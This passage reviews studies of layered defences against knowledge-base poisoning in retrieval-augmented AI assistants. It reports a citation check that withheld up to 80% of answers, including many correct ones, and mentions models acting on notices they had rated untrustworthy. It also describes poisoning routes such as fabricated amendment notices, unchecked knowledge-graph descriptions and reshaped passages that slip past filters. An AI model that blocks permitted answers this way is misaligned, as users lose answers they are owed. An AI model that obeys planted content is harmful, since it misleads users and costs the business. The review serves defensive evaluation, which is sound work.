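A defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero without recognising any false information. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) examined this in an assistant that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers using text passages and a knowledge graph extracted from the documents in a separate step.

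The assistant had three layers:

- A provenance filter favoured passages from documents on an approved list, whose hashes had to match, and pushed unlisted ones out of the context.
- A graph check removed links that contradicted a table of 145 approved facts.
- A citation check compared each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cited. If the evidence didn't support a sentence, the assistant withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original document.

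He ran all eight combinations on 72 questions with poisoned documents and 78 without, three times each. In this table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer:

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Refusals under attack | Correct under attack | Correct on questions without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
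| Citation | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Provenance and graph | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Provenance and citation | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph and citation | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | At most 32% |

The full defence tied for the lowest attack success rate, but it answered fewer questions correctly than no defence, with or without poison. The provenance filter alone let 2% of attacks succeed and still answered most questions correctly.

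The provenance filter and the citation check produced the zeros without recognising any falsehood. The filter excluded planted passages because they were not on the approved list, whatever they contained. In the main tests, the citation check never found a contradiction. It withheld answers, including many correct ones, because it couldn't confirm them.

How much each layer helped also depended on which others were on. The provenance filter raised accuracy under attack by 44 percentage points when used alone, but by only 15 when the citation check was already on. Testing each layer separately and adding up the gains would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the full system's performance.

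Three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different layer, also had a success rate of zero against the full defence. This result is less impressive than it sounds because, even with no defence in place, they succeeded only 12%, 0.5% and 9% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary attack. In one of the attacks, He had planned to let the attacker revise its text after seeing the citation checker's verdicts, but the software never passed them on. Even with the verdicts, the attacker could not have put a passage on the approved list by rewriting it. The more relevant test, which He did not run, would be an attacker who takes over the account of someone with permission to approve documents.

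### The route that no layer checked

In the attacks that still succeeded under the provenance filter, answers gave the planted value without citing a planted passage. The full context captured for two such questions contained the false claim in the graph's descriptions in all six runs. The software had written these descriptions when it first processed the documents, and they had no provenance information. None of the three layers inspected them.

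A genuine amendment got past the filter the same way. He added one to the store, left it off the approved list and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and three when it was not in the store. The filter seemed harmless to unlisted documents only because their content got around it. Closing the gap would probably block genuine unlisted amendments too, so a shop that did this would have to put its December announcement on the approved list before customers asked about it.

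The scoring rule also missed another attack. When three fabricated amendment notices were planted in undefended systems, all 18 answers repeated the false figure and described it as the new rule. The attack success rate was still zero because the answers also mentioned the genuine figure. Ten were marked correct and eight partly correct. Similarly, a scorer that only looked for "30 days" would accept the answer "Our refund period was 30 days, but a new notice extends it to 90".

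The model's confidence ratings were of little use for spotting wrong answers. Of the answers it rated 5 out of 5, 91% were correct when all the documents were clean and 62% when some of the documents were poisoned.

### Tests that reward the wrong clue

The entry screen in TriShieldRAG and the structural filter in TRIS both did well until the attacker changed the form of the poisoned documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) shows that this problem is widespread. Many tests use poisoned passages that share a superficial feature because of how researchers built them. A filter can score highly by detecting that feature, even if it can't detect false claims.

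They removed one such feature from PoisonedRAG's passages, and 93% of the passages still appeared in the search results. RAGuard, a content filter unrelated to the source-removal system of the same name, missed 19% of the poisoned passages before the change and 76% after it.

Kumar and Sahaym distinguish how well a filter ranks passages from how well it decides which ones to block. Researchers often measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. To decide which passages to block, a filter also needs a threshold, the score at which it starts blocking.

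For example, suppose poisoned passages score 0.9, genuine ones score 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. The attacker then changes the poisoned passages so that they score 0.4. Every poisoned passage still ranks above every genuine one, so AUROC is still 1, but they are all below the threshold, so they all get through.

Something similar happened in a test on medical documents, where the poisoned passages differed in length from the genuine ones. When the researchers removed that difference, their own filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its original threshold the share of poisoned passages it missed rose from 0% to 98.6%. With the threshold reset to block 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32.1%. Resetting the threshold can therefore recover some protection when a filter's scores still separate poisoned passages from genuine ones well. It would help RAGuard much less, because its AUROC fell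 from 0.953 to 0.758.

An easy test can't show whether a threshold is well chosen either. If all poisoned passages score 0.9 and all genuine ones 0.1, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 give identical results. The researchers built a rule that set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, and in 12 of 26 test conditions it changed no decisions.

The researchers also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used poisoned passages with the feature the researchers had removed, and five used passages with a different giveaway, such as length or repetition. Twelve did not report how often the defence wrongly blocked genuine material at the threshold it used. TRIS and TriShieldRAG were among the few defences tested on altered passages, which is why their failures are known.

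Kumar and Sahaym propose two simple measures for predicting which tests are too easy, but the predictions were in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of documents, attack and defence. They do not claim to have a working defence, because an attacker who knew about their filter got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it.

### The designs compared

The tests of the three layered systems used different questions, models and attacks, so only rows for the same system can be compared. A dash marks a figure missing from the main results.

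| System and layers | Attacker | Attack success, undefended → defended | Correct under attack | Clean accuracy | Refusals under attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriShieldRAG, all three | Ordinary | 79% → 1% | — | — | — | Up to six model calls |
| TriShieldRAG, all three | Adaptive | 56% → 62% | — | — | — | Up to six model calls |
| TRIS, first two | Ordinary | 67% → 3% | 74% | — | — | About 0.35 seconds in total |
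| TRIS, first two | Adaptive | 45% → 32% | 43% | — | — | About 0.35 seconds in total |
| TRIS, all three | Adaptive | 45% → 15% | 61% | — | — | 16–19 seconds extra |
| Building regulations, provenance only | Ordinary | 16% → 2% | 86% | 92% | 0% | — |
| Building regulations, all three | Ordinary | 16% → 0% | 17% | At most 32% | 80% | — |
| Building regulations, all three | Adaptive | 0.5–12% → 0% | — | — | — | — |

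The TriShieldRAG and TRIS rows are for Natural Questions. The clean accuracy figures for building regulations come from questions that no poisoned documents targeted, although the store contained poisoned documents for other questions.

The gaps make it hard to judge whether the defences are worth using. For example, the results show that the consistency check in TRIS helped during an attack, but a shop can't tell from them whether the check would block or spoil many ordinary answers.

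### User reputation and the missing conversation

None of the four studies combines a user's reputation score with the other layers. The closest is a version of Kumar and Sahaym's filter that adjusts each document's score according to its source's record, using a Beta score like the one for customers. This version scores sources rather than users, and it assumes that an outside identity service stops one person from creating many sources. Kumar and Sahaym don't present it as evidence that the method detects poison.

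Reputation could add an independent layer of defence, because the shop would calculate it from order records and not from the text the attacker writes. But that independence disappears if several layers use the same score. Suppose a high reputation lets a customer suggest help articles, raises the credibility of those articles and reduces the checks on refunds. An attacker who earns or steals one good account would then weaken three defences at once.

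The attacks in all four studies also arrive through stored documents, and TRIS explicitly excludes malicious users who attack through their prompts. So none of the results in the table show how a layered system would handle a customer who insists on 90 days in the chat, or one who combines that claim with a forged article and a good reputation.

### Testing a layered refund desk

A shop would have to fill these gaps with its own tests, on a copy of the system that can't pay real money. It could proceed like this:

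1. **Run every combination of layers.** Three layers have eight combinations and six have 64. With 100 test conversations repeated three times, 64 combinations produce 19,200 answers. If that is too many, the shop can start with the full system, switch off one layer at a time, and then test pairs that rely on the same evidence.
2. **Record what every layer would have decided.** A layer that never sees an attack, because an earlier one blocked it, provides no information about whether their failures overlap. If two layers each miss 30 of 100 attacks, independence predicts that both will miss about nine. If both miss 27, the second adds very little.
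3. **Give the testers the design and let them retry.** They should know the rules and thresholds but not the passwords, and should learn whether each attempt worked. The shop should also confirm that the adapted attack gets past its target layer and works on the undefended system. Otherwise, a failed attack may only show that it was badly made.
4. **Include honest customers.** Some should have the genuine December extension, and others should have claims that no record can settle. The shop should count refusals and wrong answers separately, with no attack under way as well as during one.
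5. **Score the whole answer and the action.** A scorer should check which refund period the answer presents as current, not just whether "30 days" appears. The shop should also count refunds, because models in *Beyond Belief* acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy.

Results from small trials can be misleading. In a TriShieldRAG pilot with ten questions, repeated runs of the same test gave attack success rates from 40% to 70%. With 100 questions, results varied by at most 2.3 percentage points.

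Even 100 failed attacks don't show that a system is safe, because the true success rate could still be up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The test should also measure how many attempts an attacker can make before the shop notices, and how much each success can cost the shop.
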